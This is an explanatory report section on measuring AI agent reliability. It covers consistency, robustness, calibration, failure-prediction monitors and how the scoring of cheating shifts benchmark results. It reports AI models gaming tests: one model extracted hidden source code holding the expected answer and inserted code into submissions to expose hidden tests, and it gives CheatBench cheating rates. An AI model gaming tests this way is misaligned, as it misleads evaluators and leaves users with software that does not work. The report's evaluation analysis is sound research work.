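Rabanser and colleagues measured aspects of reliability directly instead of fitting a reliability model. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents answered 165 research questions from GAIA and handled 26 airline requests from τ-bench. The researchers ran every task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of tools and data, and injected faults with a probability of 20%. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence.

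| Measure | What it compares | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Success and failure on the same task | Low for all models |
| Trajectory consistency | The actions taken in different runs | Similar kinds of action, in varying order |
| Resource consistency | Cost, time and number of calls | Large variation, especially on GAIA |
| Fault robustness | Success with and without faults | Close to the maximum for most models |
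| Environment robustness | Success after changes of format | Close to the maximum for most models |
| Prompt robustness | Success after rewording | Large differences between models |
| Calibration | Stated confidence and actual success rate | Better in recent models |
| Discrimination | Confidence in successful and failed runs | Better on τ-bench, no clear gain on GAIA |

Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench over the two years and barely at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the researchers attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Solving a task in different ways is harmless if they all work, so a low trajectory score matters mainly to someone who has to audit the process.

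Five runs per task is a small sample for measuring outcome consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding on every task should score 0, but with five runs per task it will score 0.2 on average, because some results will be lopsided by chance. Small differences between models near the bottom of the scale therefore mean little.

The high scores for fault robustness fit what Kraishan found about errors with a message. Suppose an agent makes ten tool calls per task, each with a 20% chance of a fault, and the faults lower its success rate from 60% to 57%. Then fewer than 3% of the faults can have ruined a run, so their dr is above 97%. The score is little evidence of how the agent handles errors without a message, such as plausible wrong values.

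Calibration and discrimination can differ widely. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which results to check. The researchers summarize both properties with the Brier score, which they calculate as 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The agent that always states 70% scores 0.79, and an agent that correctly predicts every outcome with certainty scores 1.

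Faulty tests can make a good agent look unpredictable. If an agent solves a task, says so confidently and is then marked wrong, it will appear overconfident. An earlier review found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the full set with those on the corrected set, predictability improved most.

### Telling a hard task from a failing run

A monitor that predicts failure can help decide which tasks to give an agent and whether to stop a run that has already started. The usual score for such monitors, AUROC, mixes these two uses. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen successful one, and guessing scores 0.5.

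*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two software repair tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent succeeded nine times on the first task and once on the second. A predictor that assigns a 10% risk of failure to every run of the first task and 90% to every run of the second has an AUROC of 0.90, even though it uses no information about individual runs. Within either task it does no better than guessing, because all ten runs get the same score.

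In several large collections of repeated attempts, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the usual score, AUROC, were between different tasks or different models. A predictor that used only how often each model failed each task reached an AUROC of up to 0.945. On comparisons between successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model, monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. Stopping runs early saved resources only at scores of roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The monitors improved later in a run, but by then there is less left to save.

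The same caution applies to the discrimination measure of Rabanser and colleagues, which also compares runs of different tasks. An agent could score well on it by identifying which tasks are hard, without detecting anything about its own run.

To measure whether a monitor detects failing runs, a developer needs tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't. In the three main collections, only 22% to 28% of model-task pairs had both outcomes. A test should therefore include many more tasks than the developer expects to use in the final comparison.

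### How the definition of failure changes the result

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that shows how much can depend on the scoring rule. The model cheated in more runs than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. In another, it put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

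METR calculated the 50% time horizon under three rules.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Under Ord's constant-hazard formula, an 11.3-hour horizon implies a 61% success rate on eight-hour tasks, and a 270-hour horizon implies 98%. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Excluding the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

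If a program passes only because the model found the hidden tests, how to score the run depends on what is being measured. For reliability, the run is a failure, because the program is no use to someone who needs working software. For capability, counting every such run as a failure may be too strict, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Leaving these runs out doesn't solve the problem, because a model may cheat mostly on the tasks it finds hardest.

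The scoring rule for cheating can also change which agent looks better. On CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating ranges from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Suppose agent A passes 70% of its tasks and cheats in 10% of those passes, while agent B passes 80% and cheats in half of its passes. B leads 80% to 70% if cheating counts as success, but A leads 63% to 40% if it counts as failure.
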